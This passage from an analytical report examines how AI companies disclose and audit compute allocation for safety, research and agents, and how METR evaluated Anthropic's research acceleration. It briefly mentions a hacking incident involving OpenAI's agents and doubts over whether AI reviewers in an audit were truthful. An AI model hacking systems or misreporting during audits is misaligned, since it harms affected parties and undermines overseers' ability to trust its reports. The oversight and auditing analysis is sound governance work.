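σ = ln(7,000 ÷ 600) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 1.92

average ÷ median = e^(σ²/2) ≈ 6.3

The table applies both ratios to the November median:

| Assumption about the average | Average per day | Annual use at list prices | Share of $50 billion at list prices | Share at a third of list price |
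|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the median | $2,400 | $0.9 billion | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Lowest that fits the August spread | $3,800 | $1.4 billion | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Lognormal with the August spread | $15,000 | $5.6 billion | 11% | 3.8% |

The last row is probably too high, because the gap between typical and heavy users seems to have narrowed since August. The lognormal curve gives an August average of about $3,800. If the average then grew only as fast as agent runtime, it reached about $7,000 by November. At a third of list price, agents would then account for just under 2% of compute spending. The estimate is precise enough to show that running researchers' agents took a small part of OpenAI's compute in late 2026, but not whether the share was nearer 1% or 4%. It excludes agents used outside the research organisation.

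### Compute that agents launch

Agents can control a large share of research compute even if running them takes only a small share. At a third of list price, the median researcher's agents cost $800 a day to run, which would buy 400 GPU-hours at $2 each. A single experiment on 256 chips for 24 hours takes 6,144 GPU-hours, about 15 times as much. An agent can write the code for such an experiment and start it in a few minutes.

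A calculation from the company's whole budget gives a similar result. If OpenAI used half of its $50 billion budget for research, roughly the same share as in 2025, each of the 1,500 assumed researchers would have about $67,000 of research compute per working day, more than 80 times the cost of the median researcher's agents. If agents launched jobs using only a tenth of that compute, those jobs would still cost about eight times as much as running the median researcher's agents.

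OpenAI reports some signs that agents are becoming more involved in its experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and researchers' use of agents to monitor runs had grown noticeably since January. The company cautions that its supply of compute also grew, so researchers might have run more experiments even if agents had not improved. A count of experiments also does not show who designed them. To distinguish these explanations, an assessor needs records that link each job to the person or agent that started it, as Dean and Larsen propose.

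OpenAI can already break down at least some of its chip use by model. According to the September report, it restricted work on its new Astra models on 7 August because of evidence that they might have critical hacking capabilities. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

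OpenAI gave these changes as percentages, but an assessor can work out the starting shares. Let A be the initial allocation to Astra-class models and B the allocation to the others:

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the allocation for these workloads before the restrictions, and the total fell by only about 2%. The calculation doesn't give the number of chips or cover pre-training and other experiments, so it can't show what share of OpenAI's research compute went to Astra.

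### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A company can also publish a figure as a promise. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date". The promise applied only to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many people remembered it as a fifth of the company's compute.

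That difference grew as OpenAI added capacity. Suppose OpenAI had secured 0.2 gigawatts of compute by July 2023, the same amount it had at the end of that year. A fifth of that is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 7% of its capacity at the end of 2024 and 2% at the end of 2025. The amount would be larger if "secured" included contracts for chips that had not yet arrived.

The timing was also unclear, because OpenAI wrote elsewhere in the announcement that it would dedicate the compute over the next four years. OpenAI could have meant a fifth of the 2023 fleet in every year, or a fifth in total, spread at 5% a year. On the second reading, the commitment would have been only about 0.5% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

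Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The same month, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, its compute never came close to the promised 20% and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. These sources may have had grievances, but their account fits Leike's public statement, and OpenAI appears never to have published figures that would refute it. The four years ran until July 2027, so OpenAI could have argued that most of the compute was still to come, but dissolving the team the compute was for made that argument much weaker.

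Outsiders could check very little of this at the time. They could read the team's papers and roughly estimate OpenAI's total compute, but no public record showed how much chip time the team received. Papers give only a minimum for the compute used, because they omit failed experiments and unpublished work. OpenAI could have made the pledge checkable by stating it in GPU-hours per year, listing the projects that counted towards it and reporting the hours used. Outsiders would still have had to trust the company's records, but they would have known within a year whether OpenAI itself thought it was on schedule.

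Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports OpenAI's estimate of how much compute its new monitoring adds. This more recent 20% figure is unrelated to the pledge. A 20% overhead means that monitoring uses 20 units of compute for every 100 used by the work it covers, or about 17% of the combined 120 units. If the monitoring covers only part of OpenAI's work, its share of all the company's compute is smaller.

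### What Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI publish

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI appear to have published no comparable figures for safety compute or internal agents. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, report company-wide capital spending, which includes data centres for cloud customers, search and advertising. Meta has also published chip time for some models. Its 2024 model card for the Llama 3.1 family gives 39.3 million H100 GPU-hours, but that figure covers the training of the released models and leaves out the experiments behind them. SpaceXAI's predecessor, xAI, publicised the size of its Colossus cluster in Memphis, which helps outsiders estimate the company's total computing power but not how it uses the chips.

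An assessor shouldn't treat this silence as evidence that the three companies do less safety work or use fewer agents. A company might keep quiet because its figures look bad, because they would help competitors, or because it has never sorted its jobs in this way. But the silence does mean that the industry's published safety share is based on one week of data from one company.

The figures that companies do publish are hard to compare. Pistillo and colleagues complain that AI companies disclose such information voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own metrics. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. If OpenAI has the 1,500 researchers assumed above, its 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher would mean about 8,600 agents running during working hours in November. Anthropic's figure is more than three times as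 large, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's count includes engineering work outside research and may also include sessions that are waiting for a person.

### A checklist for any disclosure

Five questions reveal most of the problems in these figures:

1. **What period does it cover?** The assessor should ask why the company chose that period and whether it included a large training run or a launch. A current rate needs a current total, and an annual total needs a full year of use.
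2. **What is the unit?** Chip time, FLOP, dollars at cost, dollars at list price and agent runtime can all give different shares. If the company adds up different kinds of chips, it should publish the conversion ratios, as Dean and Larsen recommend.
3. **What is the denominator?** The company should give the total as an amount as well as naming it. For a promise, it should also say whether the total is fixed or grows with the company.
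4. **How does the company define the categories?** For safety work, the most important detail is what happens to work that also improves capabilities. For agents, it is whether the figure includes the jobs they launch. The assessor should also check that the definitions match those behind any earlier figure.
5. **Who checked it?** An outside check is worth more if the evaluator can disclose its limits. METR kept the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Dean and Larsen would also have companies publish an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and put the figures in documents that carry legal penalties for misreporting, such as financial disclosures.

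## Checking the figures from inside the company

Most of what AI companies publish about themselves is hard to check from outside. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from the public documents of 12 model developers and found that a reader could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released with them. The evidence behind a compute figure lies in job logs, contracts and data centres, so an auditor needs the company's permission to see most of it.

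Eli Lifland, who works with Dean and Larsen at the AI Futures Project, divides the auditor's job into two parts in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026). The auditor has to confirm that the company used its visible chips as it claims, and that it isn't running other chips the auditor can't see. Job logs can help with the visible chips, but to find hidden ones, the auditor needs records from someone other than the company.

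### From the job log to the published figures

Dean and Larsen's procedure starts with the job log described earlier, which records each job's owner, chips, time, and data or model. The log also links jobs to one another. A research job's entry names the agent that started it and any jobs and agents it started. An agent's entry lists the research jobs it launched, and a monitoring job's entry lists the work it watches. The auditor can check these links from both ends. If an agent's entry lists 40 experiments but only 38 experiments name that agent, something is wrong with at least two records. The company can use the same links to add up its agent-launched compute.

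The company then converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, and the choice of unit can change the result greatly. Suppose it runs research on 100,000 GB200s and serves customers on 200,000 Trainium2s. Research uses a third of the chips, but at Epoch AI's ratios of 2.53 and 0.66 H100-equivalents per chip, the GB200s count as 253,000 and the Trainium2s as 132,000, so research gets 66% of the compute. Ratios based on memory speed would give a different answer, so the auditor should recalculate the shares with more than one set of ratios to see how much they change.

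Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. A classifier that is usually right can still badly misstate the size of a small category. In the invented ledger used earlier, capabilities research takes 64% of all compute and non-capabilities research takes 4%. A classifier that labels 95% of the compute in each category correctly would mislabel 3.2 percentage points of capabilities research as non-capabilities research, and 0.2 points the other way. The company would then report 7% for non-capabilities research instead of 4%. Human reviewers can correct for this by relabelling a random sample of jobs and measuring how often the classifier errs in each direction.

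Auditors may need AI to read the records too, which can be expensive and leave them unsure of the results. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments on a message board. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, or about $300 per transcript if one ignores the message board, and still wasn't sure that its AI reviewers had been truthful. An auditor couldn't pay that much per transcript to read every agent's work at a large company.

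A compute audit can focus on a few large jobs, because these often account for most of the chip time. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether each is capabilities research.

The company also has to estimate its idle compute. Idle chips produce no job entries, so the natural method is to subtract the logged GPU-hours from the total available. A fleet of 100,000 chips provides 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks. If the log accounts for 31.2 million, the other 2.4 million, or 7%, could be idle time or jobs missing from the log. The auditor can compare the unlogged total with maintenance records and the dates when new racks went into service.

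Dean and Larsen suggest that the company publish its allocation every two weeks and state explicitly that it isn't misclassifying capabilities work or leaving out compute that others provide. They accept that executives might lie or be misled by staff. Still, they expect the requirement to prompt a lot of internal checking, since the chief executive and board would want to be sure that what they had signed was true. A full audit every two weeks sounds hard to sustain, so the company could publish provisional figures on that schedule and have the auditor confirm them each quarter.

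Compute auditors also have no equivalent of the accounting standards that financial auditors use, so two honest auditors could approve quite different figures for the same company. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles intended to make such standards practical and hard to game without discouraging companies from managing risk.

### What a sample of 30 projects can catch

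The random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects is the simplest check in the procedure, and its strength is easy to calculate. Dean and Larsen would draw the projects in proportion to compute, so a project with 5% of the compute in this category has a 5% chance of selection in each draw. Let p be the fraction of the declared non-capabilities compute that is really capabilities work. If the draws are independent and the reviewer recognises every misclassified project:

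chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^30

The last column below shows what happens if the reviewer recognises only half of them.

| Misclassified part of the declared compute | Reviewer recognises all | Reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 79% |
| 5% | 79% | 53% |
| 2% | 45% | 26% |

The last column may be more realistic for public readers, who would see only short descriptions, presumably written by the company. An auditor who can open the code, look at the results and ask who used them should do better.

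A clean sample doesn't rule out misclassification. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong in 30 draws, the misclassified share could still be as high as 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 2% takes about 149 clean draws, which five fortnightly reports, each with 30 new draws, would supply in ten weeks. Repetition doesn't help much against a misleading description, though, because a reviewer who accepted it once will probably accept it again.

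One apparently misclassified project in a sample of 30 also gives only a rough estimate of the total. It suggests that 3.3% of the declared compute is misclassified, but the 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 17%. The project might also be an edge case that the company and the auditor classify differently in good faith. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking compute between parties that distrust each other, recommends testing for typical false alarms in advance. The two sides would also agree on a series of increasingly intrusive disclosures, the last of which would establish whether an anomaly was an error or malicious. In a company audit, the auditor could first inspect the project's code and then draw a larger sample.

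The effect of misclassification depends on the size of the category. Non-capabilities research takes 4% of compute in the invented ledger, so if a tenth of it is misclassified, the capabilities total rises only from 66% to 66.4%. If the company instead moved a tenth of its capabilities compute, 6.6 percentage points, into the non-capabilities line, that line would grow to 10.6% and 62% of it would be misclassified. With thirty draws, a reviewer would then have an 85% chance of catching at least one case, even if they recognised only one in ten of the misclassified projects they drew. Sampling is therefore good at catching errors large enough to distort the capabilities figure, but the safety figure could be wrong by a tenth or more without anyone noticing. Sampling also covers only the projects in the log.

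### Bills, chips and electricity

An auditor can check whether the log is complete by comparing it with records that the company doesn't control. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists both the amount and the allocation of compute among the things that inspectors can verify now or in the near future, but the evidence is much better for the amount.

Cloud bills are a good place to start, since most frontier companies rent many of their chips. Financial auditors write directly to a client's banks to confirm its balances, and a compute auditor could similarly ask each cloud provider how many chip-hours it delivered. Suppose the providers confirm 50 million chip-hours, while the company's log shows 44 million in use and 3.5 million idle. The difference of 2.5 million, or 5%, could come from chips that arrived late, different rules about when billing starts, or jobs missing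 from the log. For Anthropic, the auditor would need answers from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, among others.

Chips that a company owns don't appear on a cloud bill, so the auditor can instead compare purchase records with the serial numbers of the machines in the data centre. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips and mandatory reports from cloud providers, either of which would give the auditor an independent list.

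The auditor also has to ask about computing that other organisations do for the company. Contractors or affiliates may run jobs for it, and, as Lifland mentions, its researchers may use models that other AI companies host. Dean and Larsen count such outside compute among the loopholes that worry them most. Supplier contracts and payment records are the obvious documents to compare with the log.

Electricity use can help detect large errors. At Epoch AI's estimate of 1,450 watts per H100, 100,000 of them draw 145 megawatts at full load. If an idle chip draws 30% as much, a site with 7% of its chips idle would draw about 138 megawatts, only 5% less than at full load. The power draw of busy chips can vary by more than that from one job to another, so a meter reading can't confirm a 7% idle share. But if the company claimed that 40% of its chips were idle, the site should draw only about 104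 megawatts, and a reading near 140 would need an explanation.

Network and power measurements may also help to tell training from inference. In pre-training, thousands of chips work in step and exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals. Chips that serve customers work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls with demand. Some developers might split up or alter jobs to avoid rules based on these properties. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist use realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can observe to derive a way to detect this. Their result is encouraging, but an auditor would want to know how often such a method raises false alarms on a real company's mixture of jobs.

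Reinforcement learning makes these measurements less useful. Generating a model's attempts during training probably looks much the same on a power meter as answering customers, so a physical measurement might class both as inference. It also can't separate safety research from capabilities research, since an experiment uses the same electricity whatever its purpose.

More ambitious systems would verify what the chips are computing without showing the inspector the details. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* presents a first high-level design so that readers can look for weaknesses on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory. For now, an auditor has to rely mainly on the company's logs and use bills and power readings to catch large omissions.

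### The claim of a 6% error

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit would have a strong incentive to get around it. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even with that incentive. This figure is a projection for a future system, not a measured error rate.

A limit like this holds only if the auditor has a nearly complete list of the company's chips and outside suppliers, the company cannot alter the log unnoticed, and reviewers recognise most of the capabilities work that carries another label. The errors from these sources add up, so if up to 3% of compute could be missing from the log and up to another 3% could have the wrong label, the total could reach 6%. Better chip counts would reduce only the missing part. An auditor who reports a single error rate should therefore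 give its components as well.

If the 6% error is a percentage of all compute, the 66% for capabilities in the invented ledger could be anywhere from 60% to 72%. If it is a percentage of the capabilities figure, the range is 62% to 70%. Either range is narrow enough to show that a company had cut capabilities work from two thirds of its compute to a third. But the non-capabilities line is only 4% of compute, so an error of this size could double it or reduce it to zero. An assessor who wants to know about safety effort needs a separate error estimate for that line.

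### Evaluators inside Anthropic

These checks require access to a company's records, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, describes embedded evaluators as people with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. Accenture, a consulting company, will evaluate models and test safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

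On 15 October, Anthropic extended employee-like access to METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatability is a particular problem for a compute audit, because a second auditor can check the first one's work only if the company keeps the logs and the definitions that applied at the time.

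Press reports give different impressions of how free METR is to publish. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) writes that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, while EconoTimes stresses that Anthropic can require some redactions. These accounts are compatible, since Anthropic can remove some of the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion but can't stop METR from publishing it.

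Independence also depends on money. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard METR is better placed than Accenture, which Anthropic pays. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, though Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit, but they answer to regulators and follow published standards, which compute auditors do not yet have.

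### What METR saw and what readers saw

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best public example of what this kind of access allows. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of work for one person. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

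Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Most of METR's work also took place before the October announcement, so it may understate what evaluators can see now. METR was estimating the pace of progress, not auditing Anthropic's compute allocation. To check whether safety took 6% of research compute in one week of July, METR would have had to examine individual jobs and their labels.

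Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what kinds of evidence are missing. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

With inside access, METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more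 informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but only someone who had seen both versions could tell how close the estimate was to two. An auditor with access to compute records could make a similar check on the share of compute used for safety, for instance by saying whether 6% was typical of the surrounding months.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which used the same access, describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about the company's February 2026 report, found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A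 rule that reviewers must describe redactions doesn't cover evidence that a company never put in its report, so an audit agreement should cover omissions as well as deletions.

### Confidentiality and the public's need to check

Anthropic's main argument for the redactions is that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one. If METR published the details of a training method that had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, competitors could copy it, and the assessment would speed up the development it was meant to help control. Anthropic also considers compute and training information commercially sensitive. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of strategic information and threats to personal privacy among the risks of monitoring compute, and a log that includes customers' transcripts would carry both risks.

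But if the evidence stays secret, the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's honesty. In November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December, declining to give the committee the full version or the omitted information. White accepts that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

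Anthropic's case is convincing for training methods but weaker for compute shares. Knowing that safety took 6% of research compute, a figure Anthropic itself published, would not help a competitor train a better model. Publishing the definitions, chip-conversion ratios and audit error rates would reveal little more. Frequent updates are riskier, because competitors who saw capabilities research jump from 64% to 80% of compute for six weeks might infer that a large training run was under way. The company could give a regulator the current figures in confidence and publish them a few months later, but the public would then learn of a sudden change too late to respond.

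A second evaluator could check the first without any wider release of the records. If two teams studied the same records separately and reached similar estimates, outsiders would have some reason to trust the result even with the evidence redacted. Anthropic already works with several evaluators, so it would mostly just need to assign two of them the same question. The two would need to be independent of each other and of the company. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that evaluators are already short of resources, and describes efforts to build tools for audits in which the developer doesn't have to share its model.

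A test of one of Google's models shows that part of this is possible. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google the test questions. Both sides approved the code in advance, and the hardware proved that it was running that code before the encrypted weights and questions entered a protected part of Google's system. Only the institute decrypted and graded the answers. An auditor might use the same method to run an agreed classifier over a company's job log and receive only the totals. The hardware could prove which classifier ran on which log, but the auditor would still need the bills and chip counts to show that the log was complete.

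## Interpreting a change in the allocation

A company's safety share can fall while its safety researchers get much more computing power. Suppose the share drops from 10% of research compute to 6% while research compute quadruples. Safety work then goes from 10 units out of 100 to 24 out of 400:

growth in the amount = growth in the total × (new share ÷ old share) = 4 × (6% ÷ 10%) = 2.4

Safety researchers would lose compute only if their share fell below 2.5%. Over the same period, compute for all other research grows from 90 units to 376, so the ratio of other research to safety research rises from 9 to almost 16.

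The growth in a company's total compute is often less certain than the change in safety's share of it. For 2025, Epoch AI's chip estimates imply that Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold, while its reported spending grew 2.7-fold. Given the same fall in safety's share, safety compute would have risen to 3.4 times its earlier level using the first figure, but only 1.6 times using the second.

### Why a share moves

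Take an invented company that uses 60 units of compute for research and 40 for customers. Four ordinary events would change its research share:

| Event | New research share | Actual research compute | Record to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new research cluster adds 40 units | 71% | Up by two thirds | Start dates of new sites |
| A product launch adds 20 units of customer use, on newly rented chips | 50% | Unchanged | Tokens served per day |
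| Answers take half as much compute and demand stays the same | 75% of chips in use | Unchanged | Compute per token served |
| The company relabels 10 units of reinforcement-learning attempts as inference | 50% | Unchanged | Both periods under one set of definitions |

The launch and the relabelling produce the same 50%, and neither changes how much research the company does. Timing can help separate the causes. A new cluster or a new definition usually produces a sudden step, whereas staff tend to adopt agents over months. A launch may produce a spike that partly fades.

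Cheaper inference is harder to interpret because customers ask for more when answers get cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Serving customers would by now take a tiny part of any company's chips if demand had stayed the same, but demand responds to price, and newer models use more tokens per answer. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of the same model fell by about 10% a year, and the price adjusted for quality fell by about 52% a year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use rose faster than the price per token fell. Prices aren't the same as compute, but the result is a reason not to assume that efficiency gains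 free up chips for research.

An industry-wide growth rate or share can also change while each company's stays the same. Todd noticed this in the leading companies' combined revenue (excluding Google's), which grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Similarly, if a company with a lower safety share than its competitors grows faster than they do, the industry's safety share will fall even if every company keeps its own share constant.

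### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Even when an assessor knows that research compute has grown, it can be hard to tell how much of a company's faster progress came from the extra compute. Researchers disagree about this in Anthropic's case, where METR spent the autumn of 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's work.

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

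METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff on the project held this view. METR also calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private risk report. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, but AP (2026) omits this limit when it reports that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

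The estimate also depends on which models it includes. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could see a steady rate with a single jump when Mythos appeared.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 times probably overstates the change. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores misleading, and 1.9 times could be right for Anthropic.

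The pace of benchmark progress has nearly doubled before, without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Progress on METR's measure, the length of task a model can complete, sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on another measure, WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, possibly because companies had not trained their models for those conditions. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace on many benchmarks while leaving it unchanged on others. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so the recent acceleration was in addition to most of the earlier one.

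### The 80% attributed to AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably influenced the first phase, in late 2025, which would mean that AI has done more to sustain the faster pace than to start it.

Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Training compute had been growing for years, so it could explain an acceleration only if that growth had sped up after October 2025. METR could check this directly because Anthropic gave it figures for the compute used in pre-training and reinforcement learning. Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train also fits METR's finding. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure in the same way because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

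The attribution matters because Anthropic has a safety threshold that depends on it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

- It observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, "rather than acceleration in compute or other inputs".

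Anthropic wrote in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's estimate is so close to two that small changes in method could put Anthropic on either side of the first condition.

METR also reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report said about automated research. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical of the February report, which it thought did not adequately support the conclusion Anthropic drew. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought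 Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

### Tadepalli's objection

In a 28 November post, Tadepalli argues that METR gave AI credit for progress that came from extra research compute. METR had ruled out training compute as an explanation, but most research compute goes into experiments, which could have grown faster in number or size even if training runs did not.

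The argument uses the formula introduced earlier, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose AI doubles the work that Anthropic's researchers can do:

- With the same research compute, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46.
- If Anthropic also doubles its research compute, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2.

As long as extra chips cost the same as before, Anthropic has an incentive to double its research compute. Splitting the credit in proportion to the exponents then gives 55% to AI's labour and 45% to compute. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, so AI's labour accounts for 0.55 × 80% = 44% and research compute for 36%. The remaining 20% is the part METR did not attribute to AI.

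Some of METR's interviews fit this account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, quotes an Anthropic researcher who described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Another spoke of being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Running ten experiments takes about ten times as much compute as running one of the same size, so a team that works this way will probably use more compute as its agents improve.

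### Chip prices and substitution

Tadepalli's 55–45 split assumes that Anthropic can buy more research compute without raising the price it pays, which is doubtful. Anthropic paid a premium for short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, and it loses sales whenever it moves a chip from customers to research. If extra compute gets more expensive, Anthropic will add less of it, and AI's labour will account for more of the gain.

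The size of this effect depends on how easily researchers can replace compute with labour, for example by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A σ of 1 gives the formula above. A lower value means that labour and compute need each other, and a higher one means that more of one can largely make up for less of the other. If the price of extra compute rises by a factor of 2^e each time the company doubles its research compute, then for modest changes:

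AI's part of the gain = (0.55 + eσ) ÷ (1 + eσ)

Each figure below is AI's share of the gain that AI and research compute produce together. That gain is four fifths of the whole acceleration, so AI's share of the whole is four fifths of each figure.

| Price change with each doubling of research compute | Hard to substitute (σ = 0.4) | Tadepalli's formula (σ = 1) | Easy to substitute (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
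| None | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1.5 times | 64% | 72% | 79% |
| 2.5 times | 71% | 81% | 88% |
| 4 times | 75% | 85% | 91% |

The top row supports Tadepalli's claim that the result does not depend on the exact equation, as long as the price stays constant. The other rows show how much the result changes when the price does. A 50% price increase per doubling, which seems possible in a tight market, would raise AI's part from 55% to 72% under Tadepalli's own formula, and AI's share of the whole acceleration from 44% to 57%.

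According to Barlark, Tadepalli acknowledges that the price probably rises, but calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the price rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. The table gives nearly the same figure. Even then, AI would account for only 64% of the whole acceleration if unrelated causes still accounted for a fifth of it.

Anthropic might also have been slow to move its chips. If research compute rose by only a fraction f of the ideal adjustment, measured in doublings, AI's share would be 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.45f), which reaches 80% when f is about 0.31. Tadepalli finds it hard to believe that Anthropic would have made less than a third of the adjustment after a year, since frontier companies constantly reconsider their compute allocation. That seems right for chips they already have, but new data centres take longer.

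METR's figure could also be right if labour's exponent were much higher than 0.55. Tadepalli considers a split as lopsided as 90 to 10 implausible. Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on staff than on research compute, so labour should have the smaller exponent if companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. Spending is imperfect evidence, though, because companies pay researchers largely in shares whose value has multiplied, and they get some chips through partnerships whose terms may differ from market prices.

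### Two meanings of "due to AI"

METR's assessment partly answers Tadepalli. METR saw no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next 12 months, which suggests it expected research compute to keep up with what AI-assisted researchers could use. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the benefits of that extra compute, since the compute became worth buying only once AI had made researchers more productive.

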